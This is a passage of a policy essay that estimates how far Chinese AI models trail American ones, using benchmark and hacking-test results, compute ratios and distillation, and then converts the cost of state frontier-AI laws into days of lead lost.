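The best reply to the critics is that another government got a similar answer. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran 70 tests of narrow hacking skills and placed V4 between models from August and November 2025, roughly five to eight months behind. It placed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, closest to Opus 4.6, a model 4.3 months older. Overall, UK AISI put the two models' lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months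 through most of 2025. Its tests covered only hacking, and it acknowledged that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly. The results support CAISI on the size of the gap in the spring of 2026, but not on the direction in which the gap was changing.

### Votes and percentages

Stanford University's *2026 AI Index* concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The figure comes from Arena, a website where people send a request to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, and the best American model had 1,503 points while the best Chinese one had 1,464.

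On a chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The lead is also 2.7% of 1,464, but that percentage is a poor measure of capability because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the percentage would fall to 1.6% without any vote changing.

That advantage is so small that ordinary users would barely notice which model they were using. But a vote on one answer can't measure whether a model can work for hours without going wrong, and most people can't judge answers to questions that are too hard for them. Votes and tests can also rank the same models differently. GLM-5.2 came second in Arena's votes on web development in June, ahead of every version of Opus 4, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. But on the Artificial Analysis index, which averages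 nine tests of useful work, it scored 51 and Opus 4.8 scored 56.

In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, down from 15% early in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* explains that the figure compares scores on LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. Percentage comparisons are meaningful on LiveBench because its scale has a true zero, but both models scored near the top, where a small percentage difference in scores can correspond to a larger one in points lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost about 14% more. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench.

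### Kimi K3: weeks or months

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and for a few days the American lead seemed to be gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Arena's voters ranked K3 above both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for building the visible part of websites. Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) said the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. (Chow was also counting a new model from Alibaba, which owns his newspaper, the South China Morning Post.) Sacks responded that the United States could not afford to slow AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

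The most careful attempt to work out what K3 showed is *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026). The blogger noted that Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks, and that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. The list leaned heavily towards images and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. It included no tests of hacking or long documents, and little serious mathematics.

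The blogger then put K3 about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary estimate of its ECI score. Agentic tasks and short programming problems, which K3 did well, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index by scaling01's count. The ECI estimate also included research-level mathematics, where K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model. It is a better guide to general capability, but is one person's calculation from a handful of early results.

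Both figures, like Epoch's, measure how long ago the best American models were as capable as China's best are now. The forward gap is how long China will need to reach the current American frontier. The competition argument depends more on this gap, because it is about how soon China would catch up. Scaling01 estimated that, if the trend among Chinese models continued, one of them would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone gave a little under nine months. These forecasts are rough, but they suggest that the United States has more time than the backward-looking figures imply.

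Release dates also distort the comparison, because companies use their models internally before they sell them. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. Scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough safety tests add about a month to the true gap. But Chinese companies sometimes hold models back too. Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and outsiders don't know what unreleased models DeepSeek or Moonshot has.

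A week after K3 appeared, the American and British testing centers published their own results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the first test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome was a model running its own code on the target. K3 never did this, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

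In the second test, each model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two best completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts.

These results are good evidence that K3 had not caught up at hacking, but much weaker evidence about anything else. The centers called the results preliminary, and they ran only some of their tests because of how they had to host K3. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The public gets versions with safeguards, so the gap between what a hacker could get from the American models and from K3 was smaller than the scores suggest.

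People who used K3 also found it weaker than its benchmark scores suggested. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* called the early technical verdict "meh" and compared public benchmarks to take-home tests, which are fairly easy to cheat on. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* is fairer to the Chinese companies. It describes training towards benchmarks as standard across the industry, says many companies buy data for the tests they are behind on, and accepts Z.ai's published scores as real. Even so, it judges that GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than its American rivals. If everyone trains towards public tests, the scores don't necessarily favor China, but a company that is catching up knows which tests it has to match and can concentrate on them.

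### From the summer to December 2026

Through the summer, the Artificial Analysis index supported the view that the gap was small and steady. Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 50 in February, when Opus 4.6 led with 53, as *GLM-5 Scales Up* reported. GLM-5.2 was 5 points behind in June. In August GLM-5.3 scored 60, level with K3 and 3 points below Anthropic's Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises its tests, so the gaps are more informative than the scores.

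On October 28, Artificial Analysis replaced many of the public tests in its Intelligence Index. Private tests or tests with hidden answers now make up 60% of the index's weight, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ITHome. The gap between the overall leader and the best open-weight model rose from 3 points to 12. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, though Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights. Among models already available to download, GLM-5.3 and V4.1 Flash tied for the best score, at 32. Earlier that month, Bloomberg Intelligence had placed V4.1 Flash within 3% of the frontier.

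The new index also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so hidden questions can't explain the whole change. Chinese models still beat some American ones on some tests. K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on one test of work at a computer's command line. On another test, maintainers of real software projects decided whether they would accept a model's changes, and V4.1 Flash narrowly beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

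Xiaomi's MiMo models add to the evidence that AI ability in China is spread across many companies. The phone maker released its first MiMo model only in 2025, and within a year the series handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on a large marketplace for AI models (Gul 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). Traffic reflects price as well as quality, so this share doesn't show that MiMo was close to the frontier. Gul argues that dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models, so the failure of one or two would not take China out of contention.

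Ahmed (2026) warned on November 27, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. The nine-month figure appears to be Ahmed's own projection, not a measurement. The nearest measurement is Epoch's latest comparison, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), which found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. It covers only hacking, so it can't support a claim about models in general.

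In September, Tom's Hardware had reported a gap of only four months in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The figure came from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, which calculated a lag of 4.4 months from data on how long a task AI models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy. The report also compared open models with closed ones. Mozilla's figure is a calculation, while the later article's is a forecast about something different, so the two headlines don't establish that the gap doubled in ten weeks.

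| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to end of 2025 | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 Pro and American models, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, in Clark | July 2026 | V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 months |
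| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, estimated ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | After August 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The Artificial Analysis scores that Ahmed cites for late November, 65 for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one, are better evidence of a widening gap. If the tests had not changed since October, the gap had grown from 12 points to 18 in a month. But a single release from either country can widen or narrow the gap by that much. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026), though the model had not become any worse.

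Sacks is therefore right that the lead is a matter of months, but "every month counts" implies more precision than anyone has. Estimates for the summer of 2026 differ by several months. The 30-day hold in Trump's testing order is shorter than that, even if it delayed every American release by the full 30 days. Losing a month of the lead would still be a loss, but these estimates are too imprecise to show whether a 30-day hold had caused one.

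## How much compute each side has, and how copying offsets it

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates that the leading American developers have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, ChinaTalk reports. The first premise of the competition argument, that the American lead is narrow, is therefore false for compute, although it is roughly true for models. Chinese developers are still only about seven months behind, partly because extra compute extends a lead by less than one might expect. Copying probably also helps them keep up, because they train their models on the outputs of American ones.

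### What the ratio counts

IFP compares the compute that companies can use, wherever the chips are, so its figure includes chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. 80,000 Hours applies the same figure to the two countries, but a count by country gives a smaller ratio. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That is a ratio of about 7 to 1. Epoch counts chips by location, so a data center in Malaysia doesn't count as Chinese even if a Chinese developer rents all of it. The count also includes chips that no frontier developer uses.

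Astral Codex Ten estimated in 2025 that the United States had 10 times as much total computing power as China. Anthropic cites a study projecting a ratio of about 11 to 1 if Washington tightens Chinese access to American compute, but that study compares the United States with China's entire AI sector. The two estimates count different things, so they don't contradict each other. The leading developers' compute matters most for who trains the best model, but it is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that outsiders lack good data on companies' total compute budgets.

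China uses much more AI compute than it makes. 80,000 Hours puts American output of AI compute at about 50 times China's, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory, because advanced AI chips need a special kind of very fast memory that Chinese factories can't make enough of. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year contain Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours.

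Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a very different account in 2025, claiming that China was "right behind us". Blablová and Rahman (2025), who recount his claim in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, agreed that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures of computing power and data transfer. But a country can design a good chip and still fail to make many of them. Huang also wants permission to sell more chips to China, so he has a commercial reason to play down the American lead.

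The American lead in AI compute shrinks from 50 to 1 in production to roughly 16 to 1 in use, mainly because Chinese developers buy, smuggle or rent American chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute at the end of 2027. Huawei's showpiece data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

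The difference in spending is also large. Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2025 that American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, with no Chinese equivalent. Anthropic puts the Chinese government's investment in AI and semiconductors at tens of billions. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. That comparison overstates the American lead because it leaves out Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Still, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The large Chinese companies can pay for chips with money from their other businesses, but the start-ups mostly can't.

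### From 16 times the compute to 13 months

IFP estimates that the 16-to-1 compute ratio should produce a lead of about 13 months, given how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. From the limited experimental evidence available, it then estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 months of that lead through distillation. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the measured gap.

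Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling of the compute ratio is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months, provided that every doubling is worth the same. For a compute ratio *R*, the expected lead in months is:

*T* = 3.25 × log<sub>2</sub> *R*

A huge advantage in chips produces a modest advantage in time mainly because the expected lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio. If Chinese developers doubled their compute while American compute stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 16 to 8, but the expected lead would fall only from 13 months to 9.75. The 6.5 months recovered through distillation are equivalent to two doublings, so copying helps Chinese developers about as much as having four times their present compute, which is the comparison 80,000 Hours makes.

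A large advantage in compute gives only a short lead partly because frontier models improve so fast. If a 16-fold advantage is worth only 13 months, then more chips and better methods together must improve frontier models each year by as much as a 13-fold increase in compute alone would.

Astral Codex Ten values compute more highly, equating a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, or half a generation to a full generation of models. A tenfold advantage is about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling would be worth 3.6 to 7.2 months. The low figure is close to IFP's, and the high figure is more than double IFP's. The essay says that this part came mostly from personal conversations, and it shows no calculation. In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, similarly thought that even very tough export controls could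 not realistically keep the United States more than one or two years ahead (Fortune, 2025).

The predicted lead therefore depends on both the ratio and the value of a doubling:

| Compute ratio | Whose estimate | Lead at IFP's 3.25 months per doubling | Lead at Astral Codex Ten's 3.6 to 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | Epoch AI, by location | 9 months | 10 to 20 months |
| 10 to 1 | Astral Codex Ten | 11 months | 12 to 24 months |
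| 16 to 1 | IFP | 13 months | 14 to 29 months |

If the real gap is seven months, then copying, efficiency and everything else that helps China must account for between two and 22 months. IFP's estimate of 6.5 months is sensible within that range, but it is less precise than its close fit with the measured gap suggests.

The calculation also assumes that both countries divide their compute in the same way. But ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users, so American companies probably need a larger share of their chips to serve users. If so, the ratio for training and research is lower than 16 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the ratio has been stable. A model released today reflects the chips its developer had over the past year or more, so a recent change in the ratio would not yet show up fully in the gap between models.

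RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the lead in models is also small because export controls hurt an entire industry more than any single training run. A Chinese company can gather enough chips to train one strong model, but it then has few left to serve customers, train a second large model, or run the experiments that lead to better methods. If RAND is right, comparing only each country's best model understates how much the shortage of compute holds China back.

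ChinaTalk adjusts IFP's estimate in two ways. It adds about two months to the seven-month gap to account for the time American companies use their best models internally before release. It also suggests that fast-following is probably worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because it includes more than distillation. For example, Chinese developers can buy the same training data later at lower prices. Both adjustments are plausible, but a nine-month gap plus at least 6.5 months of fast-following is at least 15.5 months, which is more than the 13 months. To explain the difference, the United States would need some advantage besides compute, or each doubling would have to be worth more than 3.25 months.

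### What a model can learn from another model's answers

A developer can use distillation to target particular skills by choosing which questions to put to the stronger model, the Center for a New American Security explains in a June paper (CNAS, 2026). The technique is common and often legitimate. Companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. The dispute is over Chinese companies using it on American models in violation of the owners' terms of service.

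Distillation saves compute because imitating a solution takes less of it than finding one. American developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In this method, a model attempts a problem repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever worked. Most attempts at a hard problem fail, so the developer uses a lot of compute that teaches the model little. A developer with access to a stronger model can start from that model's successful solutions.

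DeepSeek's published experiments show how much copying can improve a small model. DeepSeek trained one on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But a model's size limits how much it can copy. Epoch AI compared several of Alibaba's Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of R1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9%.

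The savings also depend on the subject. On one set of mathematics problems, distillation replaced more than 99% of the pre-training compute a model would otherwise have needed for the same score. On a set of difficult science questions, it reduced the compute needed only severalfold. Epoch AI also considered Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size across several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of that project, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

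That agrees with IFP's fourfold figure, but the two are not independent, because both rely on the R1 experiments. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. This third estimate adds little, because Khan co-wrote an IFP report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), and may have been drawing on the same work. The R1 experiments may also overstate the benefit of copying a competitor, because DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could see all of its reasoning, whereas American companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning.

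People who train models tend to be more skeptical of distillation's importance. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as mostly a starting point, after which reinforcement learning produces the large gains in capability. Zyphra distills other companies' models too, because this is much cheaper and easier than paying human experts to write examples. The researcher thinks China has plenty of experts who could write them if necessary. On this view, losing access to American models would raise Chinese developers' costs and slow them down, but they would replace part of what they lost.

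### The accusations and the denials

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Toner (2026), testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, called this the most detailed of the reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on agentic coding, which leaves about 3 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who trains open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, examined what the companies had asked Claude to do and judged the real impact to be "very mixed", though he noted that nobody outside the companies knows how much use went undetected.

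According to Just Security, OpenAI accuses DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect outputs from American models automatically and of getting around OpenAI's access restrictions by routing requests through third parties.

In September, Anthropic made a much larger claim, that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba accounted for over 151 million of these, in a campaign aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic also said that Xiaomi had harvested its customers' coding sessions. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* had earlier observed that Anthropic had caught only independent start-ups, and reasoned that China's big technology companies need distillation less because they own so much data. The accusation against Alibaba weakened that argument. Big companies may need distillation less, but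 if Anthropic is right, at least one of them was doing it on a larger scale than anyone else.

All three accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also wants Congress to declare industrial-scale distillation illegal, and only the American companies can see the account records behind their claims. Evidence from outside these companies is therefore important. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company filings and government documents and found that researchers and companies in China routinely use American models to produce training data, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. This establishes that the practice is widespread, but it is weaker evidence about frontier models, since the documents mostly concern small, specialized models for industry.

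The US government has also made the accusation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in an April memo that foreign actors were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. He didn't name any Chinese models. The administration may have relied on what the companies told it, so the memo adds little independent confirmation.

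Chinese officials mostly dispute how distillation is described rather than whether it happens. When American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no commitments. In public, China rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to contain its industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Ahmed notes that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

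American technology companies rejected the charge that Moonshot built Kimi on stolen material in a letter opposing a ban on open-weight models, and OpenAI later signed the letter, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. Copying also goes in the other direction. The South China Morning Post reported that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used outputs from Kimi K2.5 and other models for some of its early training data.

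Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, forbade his AI division to distill other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost, as translated in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, gave another reason. It paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation merely replicates what Claude can already do, so it could help ByteDance keep closing the gap but would hardly let it pull ahead. This account is secondhand, but Zhang had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much Chinese companies gain from American models.

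### The defenses of late 2026

American companies have recently made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, run software that flags attempts at extraction, and check any reasoning that customers send back. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might lose 5% to 7% of its revenue from these measures. Its willingness to risk that loss suggests that the company believes its own warnings, although it would also gain from weaker competitors.

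Nobody outside the companies has verified these figures, and cutting the data by 96% would not necessarily cut the benefit by 96%, because the first few billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) are probably the most useful. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that about 4 billion are enough to distill R1. A developer that lost 96% of the 100 billion would still have 4 billion. This is only an illustration, since newer models have learned harder skills than R1 had, and copying those may take more data.

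Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new defenses. ChinaTalk describes a gray market in China that resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Some of these intermediaries also sell their users' conversations as training data, so the buyers never have to contact Anthropic. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly after training on the reconstructions.

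Software work is particularly hard to protect from copying. When Claude edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer needs to see each action, even if Anthropic hides the reasoning behind it. A Chinese developer can record those actions, run tests to check whether the code works, and then train its own model further by trial and error.

### Are Chinese developers more efficient?

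Another possible explanation for the small gap is that Chinese developers get more out of each chip. By IFP's arithmetic, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute needs a fourfold advantage to stay 6.5 months behind. That advantage could come from better methods as well as from copying, and we can't tell which from the measured gap alone. If better methods explain the gap, blocking distillation would do little to widen it.

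There is good evidence of Chinese ingenuity, much of it published by DeepSeek. The company's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a short piece of text), which greatly reduces the computation required. DeepSeek also invented multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by compressing the data a model stores about the text it has already processed.

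Another DeepSeek method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. Developers had commonly trained a second model to predict how well each attempt should go, so that they could tell whether the actual result was better or worse than expected. With GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and software compares each answer's score *r<sub>i</sub>* with the average for the group:

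*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes answers with a positive *A<sub>i</sub>* more likely and answers with a negative *A<sub>i</sub>* less likely. The developer no longer needs the second model or the compute to train it.

Allen concluded in a 2025 study that DeepSeek's innovations were real, and that some were "genuinely new" while American companies had found others independently. Kyle Chan testified to the House select committee on China that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. He is probably right. Even by IFP's estimate, a developer still has to be very skilled to turn a sixteenth of the compute and many copied answers into a model like Kimi K3.

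But efficiency offsets the American compute lead only if Chinese developers are more efficient than American ones, and that is much harder to show. Epoch AI tested whether scarcity gives developers this advantage. It accepted that scarcity may push them to economize and take risks with new designs, but concluded that companies with less compute are, if anything, slower to find new methods. Finding better methods requires experiments, which take up most of the compute that AI companies use. Some innovations also save more as training runs get larger, which helps whoever has the most chips. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and reasoning models.

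Publication also limits how long an efficiency advantage can last. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers can use them on 16 times as much compute. Chinese developers can copy American methods too, but they have to work out many of the details. Even with full instructions, they would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and American companies would keep improving their models during that time.

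The comparison that seems most favorable to DeepSeek is between R1 and OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train and o1 took ten times as many, though the figure for o1 is close to a guess. DeepSeek also already knew that a reasoning model was possible, and Epoch AI notes that other companies followed o1 within months too, sometimes with several times less compute. So at least part of the difference came from building a reasoning model after OpenAI had done it.

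ChinaTalk believes that Chinese models come closest to American ones in agentic coding, and it sees this as a sign of copying because the known campaigns concentrated on that area. The test results support this only in part. Kimi K3 did well on agentic tasks, but in CAISI's tests DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched the leading American models in competition mathematics and fell far behind on a private programming test. Software can check mathematical answers automatically, so a company can make a lot of progress in mathematics with its own reinforcement learning.

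The new defenses could eventually show how much copying matters, but their effect will be hard to isolate in late 2026 because Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips in the same months. Ahmed cites reports that Z.ai delayed its releases for lack of chips while DeepSeek was struggling with hidden reasoning. A wider gap at the end of the year could come from either cause. ByteDance may be a better test, if it really has stopped distilling its competitors' models. Its success would show that a large Chinese company can manage without copying, but not that the start-ups could, since they have fewer chips and less data.

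## What AI rules cost American developers

The second premise of the competition argument is that regulation would slow American developers enough to matter. The Institute for Progress's estimates imply that each doubling of the compute ratio adds about 3.25 months of lead. A rule's effect can therefore be estimated by converting the compute that American developers lose because of it into days of lead. By this measure, the state laws on frontier models reduce the lead by a few days. A rule that stopped research would reduce it much more, but no state has passed one.

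### What the laws require of a frontier developer

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These larger developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for catastrophic risks, respond to the risks they find, and protect the parameters of unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, for instance because a model helped someone make a biological weapon.

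These large developers must also publish a summary of their risk tests when they release a model and regularly send the state a summary of any risks from models they use internally. Frontier developers with less revenue need to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses. Developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

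The leading companies were already doing much of this. California's legislators wrote into the law that the major developers had adopted such frameworks voluntarily. A developer can comply with the disclosure rule by putting the information in the "system card" it already publishes with a model. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval and can publish the report on the day of release.

New York and Illinois copied most of California's law. New York's legislators originally defined a large developer by its compute and allowed fines of up to $30 million. They later adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the amended law takes effect in January 2027 and covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. The law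 does not apply to companies that only use other developers' models or build products on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Not passed |
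| Size at which the fuller duties begin | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly | Yearly, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day, more for defying an emergency order |

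The main addition in Illinois is an audit requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Because the auditor reviews compliance once a year, developers don't have to wait for the result before a release.

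Under the FRONTIER Act, the organizations that assess very large developers could see unredacted records at any time, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Under the bill's text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer would also have to report the theft of a model's parameters even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, such a theft counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury.

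### From dollars to days

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated what such laws cost. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million, and raised the total to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI to spend between $25 billion and $75 billion on training GPT-6, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% of training costs. He allowed perhaps another 1% for rules that safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

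If American developers could train a model ten times as big as China's best, then after a 2% rise in costs they could train one about 9.8 times as big. To convert this into time, suppose that a rule adds a fraction *f* to the cost of training and that the developer's budget stays the same. The developer can then afford 1/(1 + *f*) as much compute, and the lead shrinks by this many months:

Δ*T* = 3.25 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *f*)

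The starting ratio cancels out, so the answer is the same whether Americans have seven times as much compute or 16 times.

| Added cost of training | Lead lost at 3.25 months per doubling | Lead lost at 7.2 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 hours | 8 hours |
| 1% | 1.4 days | 3 days |
| 2% | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10% | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| 100%, which halves compute | 3.25 months | 7.2 months |

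The right-hand column uses the highest value of a doubling that Alexander's figures imply. Even at that value, a 2% cost shortens the lead by less than a week, and nobody can measure the lead to within a month.

The least certain number in his estimate is the cost of training GPT-6, which he guessed in 2025 and may have guessed too high. If training costs less, the same $25 million is a larger share of the total. A company that spends $1 billion on AI development over three years only just counts as large under the FRONTIER Act. Spending $25 million a year on testing would add 7.5% to its costs and delay it by about ten days. That is a real handicap, but a company that small probably isn't the one keeping the United States ahead.

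Other assumptions make the estimate too high. If a law requires tests that a developer already runs, those tests add no cost. Compliance costs reduce a developer's compute only if money limits how much it can buy. If the supply of chips is the limit, the developer can pay an auditor and still buy just as many.

### Staff time

The paperwork itself looks cheap. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, an analyst for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or roughly the work of one full-time employee. At a generous $500 an hour, that is $0.5 million to $1.4 million. Asking chatbots is a weak method, and New York had not begun to enforce the law, so there were no real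 costs to check the estimates against. Still, the analyst used them to argue that supporters of such laws play down their costs.

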